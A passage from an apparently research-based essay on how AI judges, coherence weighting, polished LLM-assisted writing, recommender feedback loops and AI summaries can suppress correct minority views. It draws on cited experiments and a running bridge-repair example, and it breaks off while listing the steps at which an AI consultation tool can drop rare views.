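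A test of comment ranking could separate a preference for style from a preference for agreement by giving a curator the same claim in two styles and two opposing claims in the same style. For the bridge, the curator could see Ben's estimate of twenty-six weeks in his own words and in polished prose, alongside an equally polished comment giving the popular estimate of twelve. If polishing moved Ben's comment to the top, the curator would be favouring style. If his comment stayed at the bottom even when polished, the curator might be favouring agreement. The test would also need cases where the unpopular estimate was right and cases where it was wrong, since a good curator should treat them differently.

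LLM judges can also disadvantage a correct minority view by favoring answers that match their own. Kim and colleagues used an LLM's answers as the answer key for other models. Whenever the judge was wrong, it marked correct answers as wrong and accepted answers that repeated its mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. Polishing a comment would not necessarily overcome this preference.

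Adding more judges may not help if they share the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that a model had given.

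## When coherence is a sign of truth

An AI ranker that favours coherent contributions can make a crowd more accurate if those contributions tend to be closer to the truth. Researchers have tested this for internal consistency by asking people for several related probabilities and giving more weight to those whose answers fit together. Probability theory shows when agreement counts as evidence. Whether polish is a sign of truth seems to have changed since LLMs made good prose easy to produce.

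### Probabilities that don't add up

Someone who gives a 70% chance that the bridge will reopen by October and a 50% chance that it won't has made a mistake, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If they bet on these beliefs, they would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge reopens by October, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened.

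The usual repair changes the numbers as little as possible. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (2006) describes this method, the coherent approximation principle, as a search for the consistent set of forecasts with the smallest squared distance from the original ones. The closest pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4. The distance between the two pairs, ι, measures how inconsistent the person was:

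ι = √((0.7 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 0.4)²) ≈ 0.14

Making the forecasts consistent reduces the person's error whether or not the bridge reopens by October. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.34 (0.3² + 0.5²) to 0.32 (0.4² + 0.4²) if it reopens by then, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The gain is small, and a perfectly consistent person can still be badly wrong, for example by giving a 95% chance that the bridge reopens by October and a 5% chance that it doesn't, when it then stays closed.

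### Giving consistent forecasters more weight

Inconsistency can also help identify whose forecasts to trust. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd and colleagues developed a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions, and it improved forecasts about sports and the economy. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues weighted forecasts by each person's likely credibility. They tested this on almost half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts made consistent in the same way but combined without weights.

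One of the weighting rules from this research is

weight = e^(−βι)

A perfectly consistent person has a weight of 1, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as inconsistency grows. The person with an ι of 0.14 has a weight of 0.87 if β is 1, 0.24 if β is 10, and almost zero if β is 100. If a consistent forecaster gives the October reopening a 90% chance and the other person's repaired forecast is 60%, their plain average is 75% and their weighted average, with β at 10, is 84%.

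Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy reported improvements of up to 30% over a plain average in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). Fifty-eight psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of the two.

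That 30% combines the benefit of repairing each person's answers with the benefit of weighting them. To separate the two, Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, repaired everyone's answers first and then compared weighted with unweighted averages. They drew simulated groups of up to 100 from the same students, and from 2,858 people who had solved a statistical puzzle about two species of turtle. They tried several weighting rules, including a rank-based rule from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019). Across the many combinations of rule and group size, the largest reduction in average error from weighting was 21.4% for the general-knowledge questions and 38.0% for the turtle puzzle, so a typical gain would be smaller.

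Consistency goes with accuracy in both tasks, but for different reasons. In the turtle puzzle, participants could use Bayes' theorem to work out the right answer from the information they had, so consistent reasoning led directly to accuracy. Nobody can work out who walked on the Moon first by reasoning consistently, but people who know it was Armstrong will answer 100% for him, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for "one of the two", which is consistent without any effort. People who are guessing will often contradict themselves.

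This explains why weighting worked better when related statements were spread out. About half of the students saw the related statements one after another, while the others answered a question on every other topic before returning to the same one. A student who knew nothing about the Moon landing could still make the numbers add up when the statements came together, but knowing the answer made this easier when they were far apart.

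Some people are consistent but inaccurate. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which satisfied the rules of probability but was far from the truth. With the harshest weighting, large simulated groups did slightly worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of these people. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer can also be perfectly consistent. Collins and colleagues also tried weighting people by their consistency on other questions, but this helped much less with general knowledge, where a student who knows about the Moon may know nothing about the next topic.

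Weighting people by internal consistency helps protect minority views because it compares each person's answers only with their other answers. Someone who gives the October reopening a 5% chance when everyone else says 80% loses no weight, provided they also give a 95% chance that it won't happen. However, a very strict rule can leave only a few people with any influence, and their errors may be similar.

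### Why prose is harder to score

In these experiments, the researchers chose questions with a known logical relationship, everyone answered the same ones, and a computer calculated how inconsistent their answers were. An AI curator that reads comments has to infer what each claim implies and whether two claims conflict. It may mistake a writer who gives good arguments on both sides for a confused one. Someone who makes only one vague claim can't contradict themselves, so a curator that penalises contradictions may favour people who say very little.

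A consistency check could still be useful for catching mistakes like Asha's, who expected an eight-week repair starting on 1 May to end at Christmas. But if she asked an LLM to check her comment before posting it, the LLM might change "Christmas" to "the end of June". Her comment would then be consistent, but she would know no more about bridges. Asking the students related questions side by side has a similar effect, because consistency is then easy to achieve and so is weaker evidence of knowledge.

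### When two witnesses agree

Agreement between people can be strong evidence. Imagine that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that two witnesses, who are each right 70% of the time, both say it is true. If their errors are independent, both will say so with probability 0.7² if the claim is true and 0.3² if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is true is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58

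or about 84%. A third independent witness who agrees raises it to about 93%. But if the second witness simply copied the first, the probability stays at 70%, because the copy would have said the same thing either way. If there was an even chance that the second witness copied, the probability is about 75%.

Agreement is even stronger evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong. If a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the right one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, a single witness is probably wrong. But if two independent witnesses name the same suspect, there is about a 62% chance that they are right. This argument assumes that wrong answers are scattered, so it is weaker if witnesses tend to make the same mistake, as LLMs often do.

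The philosopher C. I. Lewis made a similar argument about unreliable witnesses in 1946. Laurence BonJour later went further and argued that agreement could support a story even if the individual reports had no credibility at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is impossible under the standard definitions. Agreement can strengthen a story only if the individual reports already have some credibility. If independent witnesses are no better than coin tosses, the probability that their story is true stays at 50% whether two or a thousand of them agree.

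### No measure of coherence guarantees truth

Agreement is often partial. Witnesses may describe different parts of the same event, and their stories may support each other to different degrees. Philosophers have therefore proposed numerical measures of coherence. For two claims, A and B, two of the best known are

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

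The overlap measure is 1 whenever two people say exactly the same thing, but Shogenji's measure is higher when they agree on something unlikely, such as an exact date.

In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even under conditions that favour coherence. They assumed that the witnesses are independent, that each has some credibility, and that the two sets being compared come from equally reliable witnesses and are equally probable beforehand. They found pairs of three-claim sets where one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely to be true if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that ranking is wrong at some level of reliability.

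Olsson's theorem, published in 2005, covers two witnesses of uncertain reliability who say the same thing. Suppose the bridge reopened in one of ten equally likely weeks, and you ask two strangers when. Each is either an insider who knows the week or someone who guesses at random. They might agree on the exact week, or only on which half of the ten weeks it fell in.

| Chance that each stranger is an insider | Probability they are right if they name the same half | Probability they are right if they name the same week |
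|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 58% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

By Shogenji's measure, agreeing on the week is five times as coherent as agreeing on the half. It is also stronger evidence that the strangers are insiders, because two guessers would rarely pick the same week. But any particular week was unlikely to be correct to begin with. The more coherent reports are therefore more likely to be true when insiders are common, but less likely when insiders are rare. Olsson showed that one can construct such a reversal for any measure that gives different scores to some cases of complete agreement. His theorem doesn't apply to the overlap measure, which gives all complete agreement the same score, but Bovens and Hartmann's theorem does.

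According to Huemer's (2006) review of *Against Coherence*, Olsson concludes that greater coherence doesn't generally make truth more likely, even when everything else is equal. Some philosophers accept the theorems but argue that coherence is still useful. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, by almost every established measure, the more coherent of two sets is usually also the more probable one. Others reject an assumption behind the theorems. Huemer has argued for a different definition of independence, while several philosophers think a fair comparison should hold more things equal. According to the encyclopedia, though, holding too much equal could make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

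The first reply matters more in practice because a curator doesn't need a guarantee. If coherent reports are usually more accurate, a curator that favours them will usually help. But the theorems assume that witnesses are independent and have some credibility, and neither is assured in a public forum.

### Selecting reports because they agree

A curator that selects comments for agreement can make that agreement useless as evidence. If 100 independent commenters are each right 70% of the time, about 70 will support a true claim and about 30 will support a false one. A curator looking for two supporting comments can find them either way, so the reader learns nothing from them. If the claim started with a 50% chance of being true, that chance hasn't changed, but a reader who treats the comments as two independent opinions will put it at 84%.

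Hiding dissent has a similar effect in a small group. If five such people vote three to two in favour of a claim, it has only a 70% chance of being true, because the two opponents offset two of the supporters. A reader who sees just the three supporting comments may put the chance at 93%. The comments are real and independent, and 93% would be correct if no others had been hidden.

Showing comments from whichever side has more support would be better. With 100 commenters, that side would almost certainly be right, and a reader who knew the rule could rely on it. But the displayed comments would agree with each other whichever side was shown, so their agreement would add no information. The information would come from the size of the majority, and it would be simpler to show the reader the vote.

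Rewarding agreement can also help if the curator uses it to find accurate people instead of to choose between answers. If members of an independent crowd are right 70% of the time on average, someone right 90% of the time will agree with a randomly chosen member on about 66% of yes-or-no questions. Someone guessing will agree on 50%. Over a few hundred questions, a curator could tell them apart without knowing any of the answers, and could then show what the better judges think even when they disagree. The method fails if most people are usually wrong, or if some members copy each other, since copiers agree more than experts do.

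### Fluency and belief

Readers tend to believe statements that are easy to process. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that students who rated plausible statements on several occasions came to see the repeated ones as more valid, whether they were true or false. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true if its colour made it easy to read. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that rhyme made unfamiliar sayings seem more accurate.

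This habit can be reasonable. People may hear true statements more often than any particular false one, so familiarity can be a clue to truth. In a 2007 experiment, Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy-to-read ones were usually false. They then became more likely to judge easy-to-read statements false. Readers seem able to learn whether fluent statements tend to be true in their surroundings, at least when someone tells them which statements were true.

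Polished prose used to be some evidence that a text was accurate, because writing well about a subject takes time and usually some knowledge of it. LLMs have weakened that connection.

### Polished manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of this change, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million scientific preprints (papers posted before journal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers that an LLM had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

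Papers written without an LLM were more likely to be published when their writing was more complex, while LLM-assisted papers were less likely to be. This pattern held in all three collections of preprints, which cover the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science and social sciences. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2024. A curator that had learned from older papers to favour complex writing would therefore rank many LLM-assisted papers in the wrong order.

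Complexity is only a rough measure of polish, since long words and sentences can also make writing worse. Researchers with weaker results may have been more likely to use an LLM, so the study doesn't show that using one made papers weaker. Kusumegi and colleagues probably missed authors who heavily edited the LLM's text, so the reversal may apply mainly to lightly edited papers. The data also end before much better models arrived.

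Losing this signal has a benefit, because it partly measured fluency in English, and a curator that relied on it would have ranked some good work too low. After researchers started using LLMs, those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the collection, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more.

### Tailored job applications

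Job applications can be studied more closely, because employers later find out how well the work was done. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. An LLM scored applications on nine criteria. Five covered how well an application responded to the particular job and counted double. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience.

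| | Before ChatGPT's release | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among those hired | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored application showed that the worker had spent time on it, and workers who spent more time tended to do the job better. Applications written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower.

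Polish, in the sense of fluent, professional prose, may never have been the useful part. Galdin and Silbert separated the criteria and found that employers in the earlier period were willing to pay more for tailoring, but not significantly more for the general qualities. An applicant could send the same excellent letter to a hundred employers. So even before LLMs, a curator that rewards polish would have been rewarding the less informative part.

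Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because better workers tend to charge more, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers can compare little except price. These figures come from a model of the earlier market with the signal removed, and the real change may be smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied over five million applications on the same website in 2023. The correlation between tailoring an application and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the AI tool launched, but the study found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed.

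### When AI help makes good writers easier to spot

AI help doesn't always hide expertise. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

The effect of AI depends on whose pitches it improves more. Without AI, an expert's pitch might score 8 and a novice's 4. If AI raises both to 9, readers can no longer tell them apart. If it raises the expert's to 12 and the novice's only to 5, the difference becomes clearer.

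Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged which writers were experts. ChatGPT improved the applications and pitches but made them more alike, and the judges' errors rose by 4% to 9%. But the judges became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the novices. Expertise may have helped these writers use ChatGPT well, and their unaided English may have hidden what they knew.

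A curator therefore can't assume that polish is either a good sign or a bad one. It would need to check whether polished contributions are more accurate for its own contributors and the tools they currently use, which an LLM judge with a fixed preference for polish doesn't do.

Employers on Freelancer.com did adjust. Cui and colleagues found that as tailored letters lost their value, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply from the employer rose by 22%. Experienced employers also reduced their reliance on tailoring more than inexperienced ones did. A forum could likewise rank people by their record instead of their prose. Records are harder to fake, but newcomers don't have one, so the forum could overlook a newcomer who is the only person to have noticed a crack in a bridge.

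## Recommender systems and the range of what people see

A newcomer who has noticed a crack in the bridge faces another obstacle on a platform that ranks posts by predicted reactions. The recommender system learns from what readers click, and readers click mainly on what it has already shown them. Researchers have tested whether this loop narrows what people see and makes them more alike. Most of the evidence concerns songs, podcasts, shopping and political posts, where there is often no right answer.

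### How a recommender learns from its own choices

A typical recommender repeats four steps:

1. It records which items each person chose.
2. From these records, it estimates how much each person would like the items they haven't tried.
3. It shows each person the highest-scoring items first.
4. People choose again, mostly from the top of the list, and the system trains on the new choices.

A click in the last step may mean that someone liked the item, or only that it was at the top. If the system can't distinguish the two cases, an item that gained an early lead by chance keeps collecting clicks, while an equally good one further down rarely gets the opportunity to catch up.

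Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users could judge most of an item's value to them in advance, and they picked the item with the highest

appeal × rank^(−0.8)

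An item in tenth place therefore had to be about 6.3 times as appealing as the top item to beat it.

Chaney and colleagues simulated four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched items' attributes to users' tastes, one relied on the choices of a user's friends, and one inferred hidden tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. They compared these with a random recommender and an ideal one that based its recommendations on what each user would actually like.

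They then paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, they score 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is harmless, because people with similar tastes should choose similar things. They therefore measured homogenization by how far the similarity exceeded its level under the ideal recommender.

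When the systems trained only once, users briefly became slightly too similar before returning to the ideal level. When the systems retrained after every round, all four made users more similar than their tastes justified. This excess similarity kept growing, but users did not get more value from their choices. Those who got the least value had generally become the most similar to their nearest neighbour. Across the whole population, ranking by popularity increased similarity the most, and matching by attributes increased it the least.

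The simulation assumed that tastes never change and that people don't tire of similar items. It also didn't include any attempt to correct the loop. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could both reduce homogenization and give users more value.

The type of recommender also affects the range of what people see. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to simulate up to 20,000 shoppers over 15 rounds of retraining. They tested newer recommenders that generate a code for the next item instead of scoring every item on a list. Compared with older systems, these generally kept each shopper's range wider, and shoppers became alike more slowly. Real shoppers may be less predictable than simulated ones, so the difference could be larger or smaller in practice.

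### One person's range and the difference between people

Some people expect recommenders to help shoppers discover new products, while others expect them to make bestsellers sell even more. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show that both can happen at once. If a recommender leads similar people to the same unfamiliar products, each person's range grows while total sales become more concentrated. The outcome depends on how the recommender works.

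A small example, adapted from one in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), shows why this matters for a crowd's accuracy. Four articles, A to D, each estimate how long the bridge repair will take, with independent errors that have a variance of 1. Four readers each average the estimates they have seen, and the town then averages the readers' answers.

| | What the four readers see | Articles per reader | Average overlap between two readers | One reader's error variance | Error variance of the town's average |
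|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | AB, BC, CD, DA | 2 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Same popular articles for everyone | ABC, ABC, ABC, ABC | 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One personalised article each | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The popular list gives each reader more to read and makes each of them more accurate, but it makes the town's average less accurate because nobody reads D. Personalisation doubles each reader's error variance and leaves the town's average as it was. The popular list is best for readers who use their estimates separately, for example to plan their own journeys, but it is worse for the town if the council relies on the average.

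This assumes the four articles are equally good. If D's error variance were more than about 2.3 times that of each of the others, leaving D off the popular list would make the town's average more accurate.

### Personalised podcasts at Spotify

Holtz and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity in a two-week field experiment at Spotify in spring 2019. It included 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. The experiment therefore compared two degrees of personalisation and had no group without recommendations.

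Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried one. To measure each listener's range, Holtz and colleagues used entropy:

entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's listening in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their time equally between two. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. Part of this gap may have arisen because the extra listeners had narrower tastes. But Holtz and colleagues estimated that the range also narrowed for people who would have listened either way.

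Listeners also became less alike, as the average distance between one person's mix of categories and the group's overall mix rose by 6.0%. Listening was spread more evenly across the top 1,000 podcasts, where the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642. The coefficient is 0 when all podcasts get equal attention and approaches 1 when a single podcast gets it all. Personalisation thus had much the same effect as in the last row of the table, making each person's listening narrower and the group's more varied. Once the experiment ended, these effects shrank quickly and some disappeared.

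A field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, published in 2019, had found the opposite. Recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced diversity across the whole group. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in algorithms, settings and ways of measuring diversity. Knowing that a platform personalises recommendations is therefore not enough to predict whether its users will become more alike.

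### Visible popularity in a music market

Even a simple count of downloads can create a feedback loop. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without any information about other people. The rest were split into eight groups and could see how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. Each group's count started at zero, so the experiment in effect ran the same market eight times. Salganik and colleagues also tested a stronger influence by listing the songs in order of downloads.

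Stronger influence made downloads more unequal and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. A song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another, even though both groups had the same songs and the same kinds of listener. Quality still mattered somewhat. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market's ranking as a whole did not stay reversed.

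These experiments don't measure accuracy, since downloading a song because others did isn't a mistake. They show that a download count can greatly overstate how many people independently reached the same judgment. The same would be true of likes on a factual claim if readers like what they see others liking. Researchers have tested this influence on numerical estimates, where there is a right answer.

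### Engagement ranking on social feeds

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds available to the same Twitter users at the same time in February 2023, one chronological and the other ranked by predicted engagement. To make the political comparison fair, they matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones.

| | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
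|---|---|---|
| Partisan sorting (0 means none) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Concentration on a few accounts (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Different accounts seen by the group | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Users who saw posts from Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |

The ranked feed showed left- and right-leaning users more of the same accounts, which contradicts the common idea that algorithms divide people by party. Here, users' choices of whom to follow divided them more than the ranking did. But the ranked feed also halved the number of accounts that reached anyone in the group. Both corrections and mistakes from prominent accounts would therefore reach more people.

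Accounts that posted more agitating content tended to gain visibility in the ranked feed. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) similarly found that X's default feed over-represented parties at the political extremes. These feeds may show many people the same accounts, but they don't seem to select for agreement.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists made up 21.5% and 27.3%. The algorithmic feed showed Democrats more from the other side, raising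 the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, who already saw mostly conservative political posts, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that users kept following the activists they had discovered through the algorithm. If a feed pushed most readers in the same direction on a factual question, it would create a shared bias, which averaging can't remove. But many of the questions in this experiment concerned priorities and attitudes, so the shift does not show that people became less accurate.

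Some ranking may widen what people see. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, modelled a feed as a mixture:

topics shown = m × inferred preferences + (1 − m) × topics from the user's network

In their simulations, the average range of topics that users shared, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57 without a recommender. It peaked at 0.61 when m was about 12%, returned to 0.57 at about 35%, and fell to 0.36 when the recommender chose everything. A little personalisation shows people topics that their contacts rarely mention, but too much keeps returning them to their past interests.

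Wang and Chang also studied 18,076 real Twitter users who retweeted members of Congress. These users shared a wider range of topics in 2017 than in 2014, and the range then levelled off. Twitter had introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, but the average number of retweets per user also more than tripled between 2014 and 2018. People who retweet more tend to cover more topics, so the ranking may not explain the wider range.

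Another way to preserve variety is to let people choose among many feeds. Bluesky, a social network, allows anyone to run a feed with its own ranking rules. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) used repeated snapshots of the top 50 posts in 1,366 of these feeds to compare posts with identical text by different authors. In 33% of the matched sets, a feed listed one copy and left out another of similar age. Authors who were new to a feed got less exposure than those it had listed before, and newcomers lost 74% of the comparisons even when they had more followers than the competing author. The newcomer's warning about the bridge could therefore rank below the same warning from a regular contributor, even with hundreds of feeds to choose from.

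### When an LLM ranks the posts

Platforms have started to use LLMs in their recommenders, which can then rank a post by its content as well as its clicks. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave three LLMs 100 real Twitter posts and asked them to recommend ten. The posts came from 1,000 people whose political views and other characteristics were known from a survey.

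When the models saw only the text, they favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Left-leaning authors' share of the recommended posts was 3.8 percentage points higher than their share of the posts that weren't recommended. The share for right-leaning authors was 2.6 points higher, and the share for centrists was 4.9 points lower. The topics and style of the posts explained much of this pattern, but after the researchers controlled for these, two of the three models were still less likely to recommend posts by centrists. Readers of such a feed could think that opinion is more divided than it is.

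Asking the models for controversial or informative posts distorted the mix of authors about three times as much as asking for engaging or popular ones. Giving the models data on likes and reposts made them favour posts that were already popular. The posts they chose had an average of 7.8 likes, up from 2.8 when they saw only the text. An LLM can therefore help posts with an early lead stay ahead, even if it never trains on clicks.

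An LLM that personalises recommendations can also narrow the range of political views a person sees, even without being instructed to. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), an LLM re-ranked YouTube recommendations to suit people's viewing histories. It matched the political leaning of the videos they had watched as well as the topics. Someone who had watched conservative videos about energy, for example, would tend to get other conservative videos about energy.

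*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested re-ranking on the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. An LLM scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of political facts. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the feed. Moving these posts down reduced participants' exposure to them by 91.2%, and participants then felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Adding more of these posts to other participants' feeds made those participants feel about 2.5 degrees colder.

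Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. An LLM can therefore hide most posts of a particular kind without most readers noticing. That may be welcome for hostile posts, but readers might be just as unlikely to notice a filter that hid unpopular factual claims.

### From taste to questions of fact

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments on social feeds, measured factual knowledge. It used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, all of which used language models to select or rank posts. Together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties.

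None of the feeds had a significant effect on what people knew about the news, not even one that added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, which made up as much as 15% of what people saw. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. But if people learn so little from months of added good sources, losing some sources may do less harm than the simulations suggest, at least to general news knowledge. The effect could be different for a specialised question on which a reader has seen only two or three posts.

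The range of subjects someone follows is also a poor guide to the range of evidence they have on one question. Someone who listens only to engineering podcasts may hear five experts disagree about bridge bearings, while someone with much broader tastes may hear about them from a single source. To find out whether a feed affects accuracy, researchers would need to count the independent sources each reader has seen on a question, then measure the readers' errors and how strongly those errors correlate.

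When a question has a factual answer, a platform can also use that answer to correct a feedback loop, which it can't do with questions of taste. Once a bridge reopens, for example, a platform could lower the ranking of people who had confidently given the wrong date. A recommender that trains only on clicks can't make this correction in time, because clicks arrive within hours and the answer may take months.

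None of the field experiments ranked posts by coherence, and such a ranker could be hard to build. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. A ranker meant to reward careful thinking could easily reward length and politeness instead.

The effect of a coherence ranker would also depend on whether it was personalised. If an LLM scored every post for polish and showed everyone the same order, it would resemble the popularity list that made the population most alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A mistake in a well-written post at the top would reach every reader. If the LLM instead favoured posts that agreed with what each reader had already read, different readers could keep seeing different evidence. Their average estimate might then remain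 accurate, but individual readers would be less likely to discover that they were wrong.

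## AI summaries and AI-assisted writing: what happens to minority views

A patient reader can still find a comment that a feed ranks low, but readers of a summary have no sign that a comment was left out. Suppose 100 people write in about the bridge repair. Eighty expect it to take 12 weeks, fifteen expect 16 weeks and five expect 40 weeks, so their average is 14 weeks. A summary that reads "residents expect the repair to take about twelve weeks" gives the most common answer instead of the average. If the repair takes less than 13 weeks, the summary is closer to the truth. If it takes longer, the average is closer because it includes the higher estimates that the summary left out.

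*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for such summaries because LLMs could do the work of the trained facilitators who now read, sort and condense thousands of contributions, and each extra participant would cost little. But it concedes that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in the text LLMs learn from and in the summaries they write.

### Where a rare view can drop out

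With thousands of comments, developers often split the task into steps. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that works this way and has analysed 200,000 responses to public consultations. A rare view can disappear at several points, some of which also exist when people do the work by hand:

1. Sampling. Human analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the department's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. If a share s of respondents hold a view, a random sample of n responses misses it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a view held by 1%, that is 37% with 100 responses and 13% with 200. The tool avoids this risk by processing every response.
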